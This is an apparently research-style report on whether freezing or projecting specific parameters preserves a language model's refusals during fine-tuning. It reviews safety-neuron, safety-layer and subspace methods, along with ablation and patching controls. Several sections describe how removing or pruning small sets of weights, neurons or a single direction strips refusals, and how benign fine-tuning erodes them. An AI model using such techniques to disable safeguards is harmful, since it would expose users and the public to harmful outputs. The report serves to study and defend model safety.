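# Testing whether protected parameters carry a language model's safety behavior

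## Safety loss in fine-tuning and the parameters said to prevent it

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model after its main training, usually on a small dataset for one job, such as customer support or answering medical questions. It can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. To prevent this, several research groups have tried to identify the parameters that produce refusals and protect them while the rest of the model trains. Such a defense is based on a localization claim, the claim that a specific set of parameters carries the model's safety behavior. The defense can succeed even if that claim is false, because restricting a large part of a model's training may by itself limit the damage. Control experiments are therefore needed to test whether a successful defense's localization claim is true.

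### Weights, layers and updates

A large language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters, has 32 layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds another vector to it. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, usually labeled MLP, transforms each token's vector separately.

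Both parts consist mainly of weight matrices, large tables of numbers that multiply the vector. A weight is one number in such a table. Most of this literature uses "neuron" to mean a whole row or column, so a neuron in a matrix 4,096 wide has 4,096 weights. "Parameter" is the general word for any number that training can adjust.

Fine-tuning searches for a change Δθ to the existing parameters θ that makes the answers in the new dataset more probable. For examples with system prompt s, user message u and target answer a, it minimizes

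Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ).

The formula has no term for refusals. If the dataset holds only cooking questions, two updates that make the model equally good at answering them get the same score, even if one also stops the model from refusing bomb-making questions. The update norm is the overall size of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced low-rank adaptation, proposed leaving each original matrix W unchanged and training two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update, ΔW = BA. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical sizes of 4,096 for the dimensions of W and 8 for the shorter dimension of B and A. At those sizes, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or about 0.4%. The update still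 generally changes every entry of W, but the changes are coordinated because those 65,536 numbers determine all of them.

### How models learn to refuse, and how they lose it

A freshly pretrained model continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers usually add refusals with two techniques. In instruction tuning, the model trains on example requests with model answers, including polite refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training then rewards the kind they prefer. Neither technique is designed to delete what the model knows about dangerous subjects. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, describe the result as a routing problem, in which pretraining gives the model an internal representation of harmful content and safety training connects that representation to a refusal.

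Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten explicitly harmful examples was enough to make it answer nearly any harmful instruction. In this report, "dose" means the number of harmful examples in the training data. They also found a smaller loss of safety after training on ordinary public instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which contain nothing intended to do harm.

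Safety loss from fine-tuning on harmless data is now much better measured. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using only benign data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declines a request for instructions on robbing a bank. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it starts writing a numbered plan for the robbery, but after the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it still declines.

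That contrast held fairly widely. Across seven of the models, each trained with LoRA three times per dataset, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. GSM8K weakened it in only one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports substantial safety degradation from LoRA training on GSM8K in two models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for which Cao and colleagues saw almost no change. Differences in training settings or scoring may explain the conflict. Judging a defense therefore requires looking first at the unprotected run, since a defense cannot prevent a loss that the chosen data and settings never caused.

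Safety scores also call for caution because they depend on how a study classifies answers. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model explicitly declines. The attack success rate is the share that it does not refuse or the share that it answers harmfully, depending on the study. Some studies search for stock refusal phrases and count every other answer as a successful attack, while others have a second language model judge the content. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, scored 91,090 answers to harmful prompts using both refusal phrases and Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 answers. In 92% of these disagreements, the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama-Guard rated it safe. Treating every non-refusal as harmful therefore overstates harm, and the same defense can score well by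 one method and poorly by the other.

Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety, but tested neither. The model may forget its safety training, or the pull toward helpfulness may work against harmlessness. Cao and colleagues tested a version of the forgetting idea. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal vectors, then applied it unchanged to all 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated the two kinds almost perfectly in every version, including those that complied with most harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the median gap between the two kinds was 38% of its original size in models whose refusal had weakened and 87% in models whose refusal had survived. A probe shows what can be read out of a model, which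 may differ from what the model uses, but these results fit the routing account better than forgetting. Guo and colleagues also report that a few safety examples restore refusal, and that starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style opening halved the attack success rate without changing the weights.

### Choosing what to protect

Every method for choosing which parameters to protect uses a dataset of prompts and responses, the identification dataset, to select a set of parameters, the identified region. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* that the field has no agreed unit for such a region. Proposals range from single parameters to whole layers.

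**Single weights.** Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, score each entry of each weight matrix. They call these entries "neurons", so their "3% of neurons" means 3% of individual weights, and nobody should compare it directly with a percentage of rows or columns. They use two scores, both borrowed from pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make a model smaller. The SNIP score is

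I(Wᵢⱼ) = average over the dataset of |Wᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ|,

where L is the model's loss on a refusal, −log p(response | prompt). The product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.01. A larger weight to which the loss is insensitive scores less.

The Wanda score needs no gradient. It multiplies the size of the weight by the size of the signal that reaches it:

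I(Wᵢⱼ) = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂,

where Xⱼ collects the values arriving at input j while the model processes the responses. A weight of 0.5 on a faint input and a weight of 0.05 on an input ten times stronger come out equal.

High scores on refusals are not enough, because a model also needs many of the same weights to write grammatical English. Wei and colleagues therefore compute a second set of scores on general instructions with the safety-related ones filtered out. They then take the top q% of weights in each row by safety score and strike out any that also fall in the top p% by utility score:

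S(p, q) = Sˢᵃᶠᵉᵗʸ(q) − Sᵘᵗⁱˡⁱᵗʸ(p).

With p and q both at 5%, each list takes about 205 candidates from a row of 4,096 weights, and only the safety candidates that are not on the utility list are kept. Both p and q can be set freely, and the paper's search covered a grid of values from 0.1% to 90%.

**Neurons.** Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, work with rows and columns. They switch a neuron off by setting its parameters to zero, feed in a harmful query x, and measure how far the layer's output moves:

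importance of N for x = ‖h₋N(x) − h(x)‖₂.

A neuron counts as a safety neuron if this distance exceeds a threshold for every query in the dataset, so adding queries can shorten the list but not lengthen it. The distance reflects any disturbance in how the model processes a harmful query, even one that doesn't affect the refusal, so a neuron that helps to parse every English sentence could qualify. Zhao and colleagues partly address this in a variant for later fine-tuning that excludes "foundation neurons", which ordinary tasks also depend on.

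**Contiguous layers.** *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* looks for a block of neighboring layers in the middle of the model. Li and colleagues, who reimplemented the search, describe its two stages. The first takes random pairs of queries, some with two harmless queries and others with one harmless and one harmful, and compares their internal vectors at the last prompt token in each layer. In the earliest layers, both kinds of pair look equally similar. In later layers, the vectors in mixed pairs become less similar than those in harmless pairs, and this gap widens rapidly before leveling off. The layers where it widens give a first estimate of the block.

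The second stage refines the edges of a candidate block by multiplying all its weights by a constant and counting refusals on 731 harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. If the constant is above one, adding a safety layer to the block should raise the count and adding an irrelevant layer should lower it, so the edge is where the count peaks. The resulting blocks are narrow. Lee and colleagues list the published ones as, for example, layers 6 to 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 11 to 15 of 32 in Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model.

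The first stage finds where a model starts to treat harmful and harmless prompts differently, which may not be where it produces the refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of one multilingual model, found that harm became readable in the middle layers. It also found that the internal change that accompanies a refusal pointed in a nearly unrelated direction and grew in magnitude from 13.7 at layer 11 to 81.7 at layer 18. Together with the probe results of Cao and colleagues, this suggests that a search based on diverging prompts might protect the part of the process that benign fine-tuning leaves mostly intact anyway. Refining the search by counting refusals is meant to guard against that, since it measures behavior.

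**Subspaces.** Safety behavior may depend on a direction that runs through all the weights in a matrix. Researchers usually start with the change that alignment training makes to the matrix, D = W_aligned − W_base. Singular value decomposition breaks D into separate directions and ranks them by how much of the change each accounts for. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) takes the k strongest directions, the columns of a matrix Uₖ, as the candidate safety subspace.

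A weakness of this definition is that for a typical open model, D is the chat version minus the base version, so it includes everything the model learned between the two, even how to hold a conversation. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore also built a D from training on safe responses alone. They concluded that the strongest directions in either version of D reflect general learning and make both helpful and harmful updates more effective. Wei and colleagues instead find directions by decomposing the outputs that a weight matrix produces on refusals. They then remove the part of the leading directions that is also covered by the leading directions for general text.

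These searches do not agree, even roughly, on which parts of a model carry safety behavior. Zhao and colleagues place their neurons mostly in attention (77% of them in Llama-2-7B-Chat) and in the first several layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), which transplanted weights from one model to another, places transferable refusal mostly in the MLP parts, especially in layers 8 to 11. Guo and colleagues see the sharpest safety-specific change after fine-tuning in the MLP of the very last layers. The studies used different models and measured different things, so each could be right about what it measured, but they cannot all have found the single place to defend.

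### Freezing and projecting

Freezing keeps the region a method has chosen from changing during fine-tuning. To freeze whole layers under LoRA, the trainer attaches no low-rank matrices to them. To freeze single weights or neurons, the trainer sets their gradients to zero at every step. This may not be enough, because an optimizer with weight decay can still shrink those weights. Comparing the frozen weights before and after training shows whether they changed. Directions are harder to freeze than weights, so Wei and colleagues tested freezing only on single weights.

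Projection leaves training unconstrained and edits the weight update ΔW afterward. With P = UₖUₖᵀ, PΔW is the part of the update inside the safety subspace, and (I − P)ΔW is the part outside it. Two opposite edits have been proposed, and Ponkshe and colleagues tested both. One keeps only the inside part, on the theory that movement along the alignment directions is safe. The other removes the inside part, on the theory that fine-tuning should not overwrite those directions.

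Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, follow the first prescription. For each layer, they compute the difference V between aligned and unaligned weights and form the projection Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. They then compare the fine-tuning update ΔW with its projection ĈΔW by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction. They replace the update with its projection only in layers where the similarity falls below a threshold τ. They hypothesize that departure from the direction of V is the root cause of lost safety, and they report a good balance when the method projects about 11% of layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

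A control has to match how much the projection shrinks the update. For any true projection, the cosine between ΔW and its projected version equals ‖PΔW‖ / ‖ΔW‖, the fraction of the update's length that survives. The threshold therefore selects the layers where projection shortens the update most. If half the squared length survives in a layer, the update's norm falls to 71% of its original value. Safe LoRA's default shortcut, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F, is not a true projection and rescales each direction by an amount that depends on V, so its effect on the update's size has to be measured. With the exact formula, Ĉ is the identity matrix when V is square and of full rank, so it leaves the update unchanged. Anyone reimplementing it should check the rank of V before attributing a gain to the projection.

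### Two explanations of a gain

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful prompts after fine-tuning with a defense, but only 20% after fine-tuning without it. The defense may have worked by protecting the parameters that carry refusal, but the gain may equally come from generic regularization, where limiting training helps regardless of which parameters are limited. Freezing always reduces the number of parameters being trained, and projection nearly always shortens the update, so either could preserve refusals by keeping the model closer to its state before fine-tuning.

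Independent evidence makes it plausible that restraining fine-tuning in general, rather than protecting particular parameters, preserves safety. Guo and colleagues found that two methods that target no particular parameters slowed the early collapse of refusal compared with full fine-tuning. These were LoRA and ASAM, a training method that steers toward solutions where small weight changes matter little. Their protection faded as the amount of data grew. Cao and colleagues also found more harmful compliance after full fine-tuning (54% to 84%) than after LoRA (34% to 59%) in Llama-3.1-8B on instruction-style data, although the two kinds of run also used different learning rates. However, Guo and colleagues attribute the benefit of both methods to more stable behavior in the last layers, so a general restraint can still work through its effect on a specific part of the model.

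The two explanations can each account for part of a gain, which makes it useful to put a number on the split. The generic share is the part of the defense's gain that a control also achieves:

(control − unprotected) / (defense − unprotected).

If a control that freezes an equal number of parameters elsewhere reaches 65% refusal in the example above, the generic share is (65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.75, so at most a quarter of the defense's gain can come from which parameters it freezes. The ratio is unstable when the defense raises refusal only slightly, and estimating it takes repeated runs. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, harmful compliance typically varied by 5 points across three runs that differed only in random seed, and by 26 points in the worst case.

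Five kinds of test help determine whether protected parameters carry a model's safety behavior. Ablation removes or zeroes the identified region in the finished model to see what behavior is lost. A matched control freezes the same number of parameters elsewhere. Lee and colleagues, who froze 18 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, ran this control at the opposite end of the stack to separate the effect of position from that of lost capacity. A scale-matched control shrinks the whole update to the norm that the defense would leave, without changing its direction. Repeating the search with other data tests whether it finds the same region. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the number of parameters found by every search divided by the number found by at least one. Tracking measures the damage over the course of training, for instance by copying the original model's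 internal state into the fine-tuned model one layer at a time. The transition depth is the shallowest layer at which this copying restores at least half of the recoverable refusal.

| Test | Prediction if the location is right | Prediction if any restraint would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Refusal collapses and other abilities mostly survive; removing an equal random set does little | None: the gain does not depend on what ablation shows |
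| Freezing elsewhere | The matched control loses refusals that the defense saves | The matched control saves about as many |
| Equal shrinkage | At the same update norm, the defense saves more refusals | Shrinking the update saves about as many |
| Repeated search | Other data and seeds lead to largely the same region, with IoU near 1 | Regions may differ freely, and each protects about equally well |
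| Tracking through training | Damage begins in the region; protecting it stops the loss | Loss follows the amount of change; with enough training, damage can arise in the parameters left free |

In the first row, a failed ablation is strong evidence against a localization claim, but a successful one does not rule out generic regularization. The freezing and shrinkage controls test the cause of a gain most directly. Matching the number of parameters does not guarantee equal capacity to learn, so a matched control should also report how well the model learned its new task. A control that learned far less could keep its refusals more easily. If the defense and the control both end with almost no refusals, the localized defense has failed at that dose and there is no gain to explain.

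### Three criteria for a safety region

Li and colleagues propose that a region should meet three conditions to count as a safety region. Reliability means that constraining or modifying the region changes how the model responds to safety-related questions. Locality means that doing so does not affect the model's other abilities. Convergent identifiability means that different identification datasets, even ones covering different categories of harm, lead to the same region. They report that most earlier work had checked reliability and locality to some extent, but none had checked convergence. When they tested it, the regions identified from different datasets mostly had low to moderate overlap.

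Their definition of reliability is broad. Ablating a region, scaling it and freezing it during harmful fine-tuning all count as ways to show it, but these experiments have different implications. A successful ablation shows that the current model needs the region intact in order to refuse. A defense requires that keeping the region intact be enough to preserve refusal while the rest of the model changes. Locality does not show this either, since it only means that the region does little besides safety.

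Fine-tuning can change any parameter that isn't frozen, and those changes may be enough to make the model comply with harmful requests even if the protected parameters stay the same. Li and colleagues raise the related possibility that other neurons take over the function of a frozen region. As a precedent, Lee and colleagues cite research on editing facts in language models, which found that the layer where tracing methods locate a fact was not the best layer to edit. Published results on freezing conflict. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports that freezing largely preserves safety, but Wei and colleagues found that it helped only when there was very little training data and more than half of the weights were frozen.

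Low overlap between the parameters found with different datasets makes it doubtful that a search has found anything intrinsic to the model, but Li and colleagues present their result as a finding about consistency and do not deny that the methods have worked in particular settings. High overlap would not be enough to show that the parameters carry the safety behavior, because even if ten datasets all led to the same middle layers, training the layers above them could still undo the model's refusals.

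## Removing or restoring the identified parameters

A freezing defense depends on the model using the identified region to refuse. Researchers can check this in the finished chat model, before any fine-tuning, by removing the region and seeing whether refusals disappear. They can also copy the region's activations (the values its neurons produce for each token) into a model that refuses less and see whether refusals appear. Some studies use probes instead, which provide much weaker evidence.

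### Probes and the base-model control

An accurate probe doesn't show that a model's information about harm came from safety training. To test whether it did, Lee and colleagues trained probes at four depths in three aligned models and in their base models, which had no safety training. They used 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from one public dataset. Each aligned model and its base model received identical tokens, so only the weights differed.

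They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The aligned models scored 0.946 to 0.976 and the base models 0.907 to 0.944. A classifier that used only the words in each prompt, without a language model, scored 0.834 to 0.846. At layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the aligned model scored 0.972 and its base 0.944. The base model's margin above chance was therefore 94% of the aligned model's, and the word-only classifier's was up to 73%. The aligned models' advantage over the base models was about the same at every depth (0.026 to 0.043), so the probe results don't identify any particular layer.

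The choice of prompts can inflate these scores further. Many studies take harmful prompts from the standard AdvBench list and harmless ones from Alpaca. Lee and colleagues found that word counts alone separate those two sets with an AUROC of 0.992, so a near-perfect probe trained on them may have learned little more than vocabulary.

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) concludes that refusals do not depend on reasoning, because probe accuracy was nearly 100% at every layer and barely changed when the attention heads most important for reasoning were switched off. That may be true, but a probe can remain almost perfectly accurate in a model that complies with most harmful requests, as Cao and colleagues found with fine-tuned models. Counting refusals with the reasoning heads switched off would be a better test.

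Wei and colleagues used probes to choose which attention heads to remove from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Probes on more than half of the model's 1,024 heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. They removed between 10 and 300 of the heads with the most accurate probes. For the same remaining general ability, this reduced refusals less than removing individual weights chosen by safety and utility scores. Information about harm is so widespread in the model that locating it hardly narrows the search for what produces refusals.

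### How to run an ablation

A full ablation test has five steps:

1. Find the region with one set of harmful prompts, and keep a different set for scoring.
2. Score the intact model on refusal, on general ability and on the coherence of its answers.
3. Set the region's parameters to zero and repeat all the scores.
4. Restore the region, then remove several random sets of the same size, taking as many parameters from each layer as the region has there.
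5. Remove a set at least as large that the search ranked as unimportant for both safety and general ability.

The random sets show whether the search did better than chance. They have to match the region layer by layer because some layers tolerate damage better than others. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) cites earlier work that found parameters in the early layers that the model depends on for every task. A single random draw isn't enough because it may hit one of these parameters or miss them all.

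The redundant set is an easier control to pass, since the search picked it for having little effect, but its size makes it useful. If removing ten times as many parameters doesn't change refusals, the number removed cannot explain why removing the smaller region did. A third control removes parameters that matter only for general ability, to show how the safety score changes when the model loses that ability.

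Coherence needs a separate score because a broken model can distort the refusal rate in either direction. Gibberish contains no refusal phrase, so phrase matching counts it as a successful attack. But a broken model can repeat "I cannot" indefinitely and appear cautious. Lee and colleagues accept a refusal only if its perplexity under the original model is below 50. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Most gibberish scores high, but repetitive loops score low and pass the check. A second check, on how often short word sequences repeat, found 1,273 degenerate answers among 28,417 that had counted as coherent refusals. About 90% of the degenerate answers came from a control run that used ablation.

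### Removing single weights

The most cited ablation results come from Wei and colleagues (2024), who tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and its 13B version. They removed weights that scored high for safety but not for utility, using 420 AdvBench instructions to find these weights and another 100 to measure attack success. Removing fewer than 3% of all weights pushed attack success close to 1, both in normal use and under two kinds of deliberate attack. Average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 in the intact model. For the deliberate attacks alone, removing less than 1% was enough, and accuracy stayed above 0.53.

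The loss of general ability, which the paper calls mild, is larger than it looks on the raw accuracy scale. Three of the six tasks offer two answers and the other three usually offer four, so guessing would average about 0.375. A fall from 0.58 to 0.50 would remove about two fifths of the intact model's lead over guessing.

Wei and colleagues also removed the weights with the highest safety scores without excluding those important for utility. Attack success again rose to its maximum, but accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. They counted an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked certain refusal phrases, so attack success in a model this damaged is almost no evidence about safety. The same contrast appeared when they removed directions instead of weights. Removing the single direction most important for refusals, out of 4,096, cut accuracy to 0.38. When they excluded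 directions important for general text, they could raise attack success in normal use to 0.71 while accuracy stayed at 0.58.

These results support the subtraction step, but they lack a matched control. In a different experiment, the paper compares random pruning with removing the weights that have the lowest safety scores. Removing 10% of weights at random reduced accuracy to below 0.5 and noticeably weakened safety, while removing the lowest-scoring weights left accuracy mostly stable and made the model slightly more resistant to attacks. So the safety score ranks weights better than chance does, but the main result still needs a comparison with removing a random set of under 3% of the weights.

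The search also gave the identified weights an advantage over a random control. Wei and colleagues tried a grid of cutoffs for the two scores and reported the best trade-offs between attack success and accuracy. A fair random control would get a similar number of attempts, and its best results would be reported in the same way.

### Removing whole neurons

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, ran larger controls. They removed whole neurons and input channels, which they call units, and scored each one by

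importance of unit j = (variance of the signal through j) × ‖weights reading j‖².

Li and Kim scored each unit once on harmful prompts and once on general ones. A unit whose signal never varies scores zero, however large the weights applied to it. They called units with a low total score "redundant". They classified units with a large difference between the two scores as exclusive to safety or exclusive to utility, and called the rest "complex", meaning that they served both purposes.

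The table shows the effect of removing each group of parameters. Perplexity is measured on ordinary Wikipedia text. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message.

| Units removed | Share of units | Perplexity | Average accuracy | Attack success with system prompt | Attack success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B-Chat:** none | 0% | 6.49 | 58.3% | 3% | 18% |
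| Safety only | 1.3% | 6.76 | 56.9% | 19% | 84% |
| Redundant | 14.8% | 8.32 | 55.5% | 6% | 19% |
| Utility only | 13.3% | 180.2 | 42.7% | 23% | 48% |
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct:** none | 0% | 7.74 | 61.2% | 2% | 29% |
| Safety only | 1.4% | 9.06 | 57.6% | 80% | 93% |
| Redundant | 6.6% | 8.52 | 60.8% | 1% | 24% |
| Utility only | 6.8% | 269.2 | 44.4% | 16% | 24% |

For Llama-2-7B-Chat, Li and Kim report average attack success rates of 10% for the intact model, 66% without the safety-only units and 14.6% without the redundant ones. These do not match the two columns they are supposed to summarize, whose plain averages are 10.5%, 51.5% and 12.5%. The Llama-3 averages do match. Either way, removing the safety-only units, 1.3% of the total, had a large effect on refusal, while removing 11 times as many redundant units had very little. By the plain averages, removing the redundant units raised attack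 success by 2 points, 5% of the 41-point rise from removing the safety-only units.

Removing the utility-only units from Llama-2 reproduced 25 of the 41 points of the rise in attack success, although these units were selected to have little to do with safety. The model's perplexity reached 180, which means it could barely produce normal text, so broken answers may explain much of the rise. In Llama-3, however, removing utility-only units damaged the text even more, and attack success without a system prompt fell slightly. Breaking a model can therefore change its safety score a lot or very little, depending on the model.

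Whether the safety-only units are necessary also depends on the prompt. With these units removed, Llama-2 failed on 84% of harmful requests without a system prompt but only 19% with one. Something else in the model could still produce refusals when the system prompt served as a reminder. Llama-3 had much less remaining ability to refuse, failing on 93% of requests without a system prompt and 80% with one. Ablations that test only one prompt format could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same units, depending on the format used.

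Li and Kim did not include a random 1.3% of units for comparison, and they chose how many units to remove based on the resulting safety and utility scores. Both choices favor the identified region, but neither could plausibly explain a difference as large as that between 84% and 19%.

Later studies have found the same general pattern. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites several in which removing 1% to 5% of neurons substantially weakened safety with little effect on general ability.

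### Refusal phrases and actual compliance

Liu and colleagues, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a much smaller region and a better random control. Their method measures the gap between two sets of scores that the model gives to possible first words of its answer:

F = average score of refusal openings ("Sorry", "I") − average score of compliant openings ("Sure", "Here").

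A positive F predicts a refusal, and the sign of F matched the generated answer for 94% to 100% of harmful prompts in three model families. To find the neurons behind the gap, the researchers ran each harmful prompt twice, once as written and once with a key word misspelled. Each MLP neuron n then received the score

Iₙ = cₙ · Δaₙ,

where Δaₙ is the change in the neuron's activation between the two runs, and cₙ is how strongly its output weights push toward refusal openings. If the misspelling lowers an activation by 2 and cₙ is 0.5, the neuron accounts for a drop of 1 in the gap. A neuron that reacts strongly but has no influence on the first word scores close to zero.

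In Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, zeroing the top 50 of 350,208 neurons (0.014%) cut the refusal gap by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57% on 200 new ones. Zeroing 50 random neurons in the same layers changed the gap by 0.2%, and zeroing 50 neurons from early layers changed it by 0.7%. Even zeroing random sets of 1,000 neurons, with the same number per layer as the top 1,000, changed it by no more than 1%. An ablation can hardly give clearer evidence that these particular neurons affect the refusal gap.

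Across 520 AdvBench prompts, removing the 50 neurons changed the form of the answer in 80% of cases, but only three answers complied, all with disclaimers. In 57% of cases, the model dropped its usual "I'm unable to assist" and instead warned that the request was illegal or unethical. It still gave these warnings after 500 neurons were removed. Liu and colleagues conclude that the 50 neurons control which refusal template the model uses, and that its caution comes from elsewhere. Counting only stock refusal phrases could have made the model's safety appear to collapse.

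Another result in the same paper fits poorly with this. The model had refused 14 of the 16 original prompts, and after the ablation, its answers to 12 of those 14 counted as compliant. These answers stopped after 60 tokens, so the shorter test may have counted the start of a warning as compliance. Whatever the reason, the difference between 12 of 14 and 3 of 520 shows how much an ablation result can depend on the scorer.

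Liu and colleagues generated no text from the models with random neurons removed, because they thought a shift of less than 1% was very unlikely to change the answer. That is reasonable, but the same experiment showed that a 64% fall in the gap could leave nearly all harmful requests unanswered. A study that claims a behavioral effect should also report how its controls behave.

Removing 50 neurons reduced the gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. In Gemma-2-9B, removing neurons had no effect, however many the researchers removed. Removing 1,000 neurons from Llama-3.2-3B ended all 12 refusals, but about half of the answers were garbled.

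Importance scores were also poor evidence without an ablation. Liu and colleagues applied the same procedure to eight behaviors of Qwen3-4B and found high-scoring neurons for each. Removing those neurons had a large effect on safety and on agreement with a user's false claims, but no effect on the other six behaviors, which included factual recall, mathematics and the choice of language.

Other recent studies disagree about how small the critical part can be. Liu and colleagues cite a result in which removing one attention head from Llama-2 raised attack success from 0.04 to 0.64. HyperAI, a site with automated summaries of papers, describes a paper in which suppressing a single neuron bypassed refusal in seven models. These results are hard to compare with the 50-neuron result unless the scorer distinguishes answers that only lack refusal phrases from answers that are harmful and usable.

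### Restoring activations

Removing part of a model can cause damage for reasons that have little to do with what that part normally does. In a restoration test called activation patching, the researcher copies selected activations from a model that refuses more into one that refuses less, then checks whether refusals return. This tests whether the selected neurons are enough to restore the behavior while everything else stays the same.

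*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (NeurIPS 2025, earlier titled *Finding Safety Neurons*) applies this to whole answers. It compares an instruction-tuned model with the same model after additional safety training. The first step is to run both models on the same text and measure the root mean square difference in each MLP neuron's activations. The neurons that differ most, about 5% of the total, become the candidates.

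The second step generates an answer one token at a time. At every token, the researchers run the safer model on the text so far, record the candidates' activations, and write them into the less safe model. That model then chooses the next token, which joins the text, and the cycle repeats. Repeating it matters because a model can start with a refusal and still go on to answer the request. The resulting causal effect is

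C = (patched score − original score) / (safer model's score − original score).

If the original model scores 20 for safety, the safer one 80 and the patched one 74, C is (74 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 90%. A value of 0 means the copied neurons made no difference to the safety score.

The paper's main claim is that patching 5% of neurons recovers more than 90% of the safety performance. The detailed figures in Papernotes' *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, a web summary of the paper, are somewhat lower. When patching starts from instruction-tuned models, the 16 results (four models on four safety benchmarks) range from 68% to 101%, and only three are above 90%. The averages per model are between 79% and 88%. That is still a large effect for one neuron in 20, and general ability hardly changed. Random sets of neurons of equal size did significantly worse for all the models, with p-values from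 about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁸.

Neurons chosen by ablation did badly in this test. The paper compared its own neurons with two sets chosen that way, one found by pruning and one by SN-Tune, the method of Zhao and colleagues. According to Papernotes, the causal effects of those two sets typically fell between −10% and 30%. The suggested explanation is the "Hydra effect", in which other components compensate when one is removed, so ablation is a misleading guide to which components matter.

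A simpler possible explanation is that patching can only transfer a difference between two models. A neuron may be essential for refusal and yet behave identically in both, for example because it recognizes the subject of a request. Zeroing it would do great damage, but copying its activations from one model to the other would change nothing. The paper chose its own neurons because they differed between the models, which gave them an advantage in a test based on that difference. The ablation-chosen neurons' failure on this test is evidence against the claim that they contain what safety training added, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that the finished model needs them.

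Some regions pass both tests. When Liu and colleagues copied the activations of their 50 neurons from harmful prompts into runs on six harmless ones, the model refused all six. The patch accounted for 89.5% of the difference in the refusal gap. *Who Transfers Safety?* reports that activating or suppressing a small set of neurons affects refusal, and that some of these neurons serve several languages. But passing both tests doesn't prove that a region carries safety behavior, since the Qwen3-4B neurons also passed both and controlled little more than the wording of a refusal.

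### Why a necessary region may not be worth freezing

A successful ablation does not show that keeping the region intact would be enough to preserve refusal, because it does not measure how far fine-tuning could shift the contributions of the rest of the model. The refusal gap is approximately a sum of contributions from different parts of the model. Suppose that the identified neurons contribute +5 and all other parts contribute −2. The gap is +3, so the model refuses. Removing the neurons leaves −2, so the model complies and the ablation succeeds. If a developer instead freezes those neurons, and fine-tuning moves the contribution of the other parts from −2 to −6, the gap becomes −1 and the model complies, even though the frozen neurons still contribute +5.

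*Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs* (Wang, 2025) argues that further training for tasks such as reasoning leaves a model's safety mechanisms intact but masks them with stronger task-specific functions. Removing neurons associated with reasoning sharply reduced harmful answers, while removing random neurons had no effect. If the original mechanisms were still there, freezing them during the further training would probably not have prevented the loss of safety.

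Even the +5 in the example is optimistic, because freezing a neuron fixes its weights but not its activations, which also depend on signals from earlier layers that fine-tuning may have changed. Safety behavior can change even when the original weights don't, as it did in the models used for activation patching. Their safety training used (IA)³, which only multiplies activations by learned factors, so the safer and less safe models had the same underlying weights and differed only in those factors.

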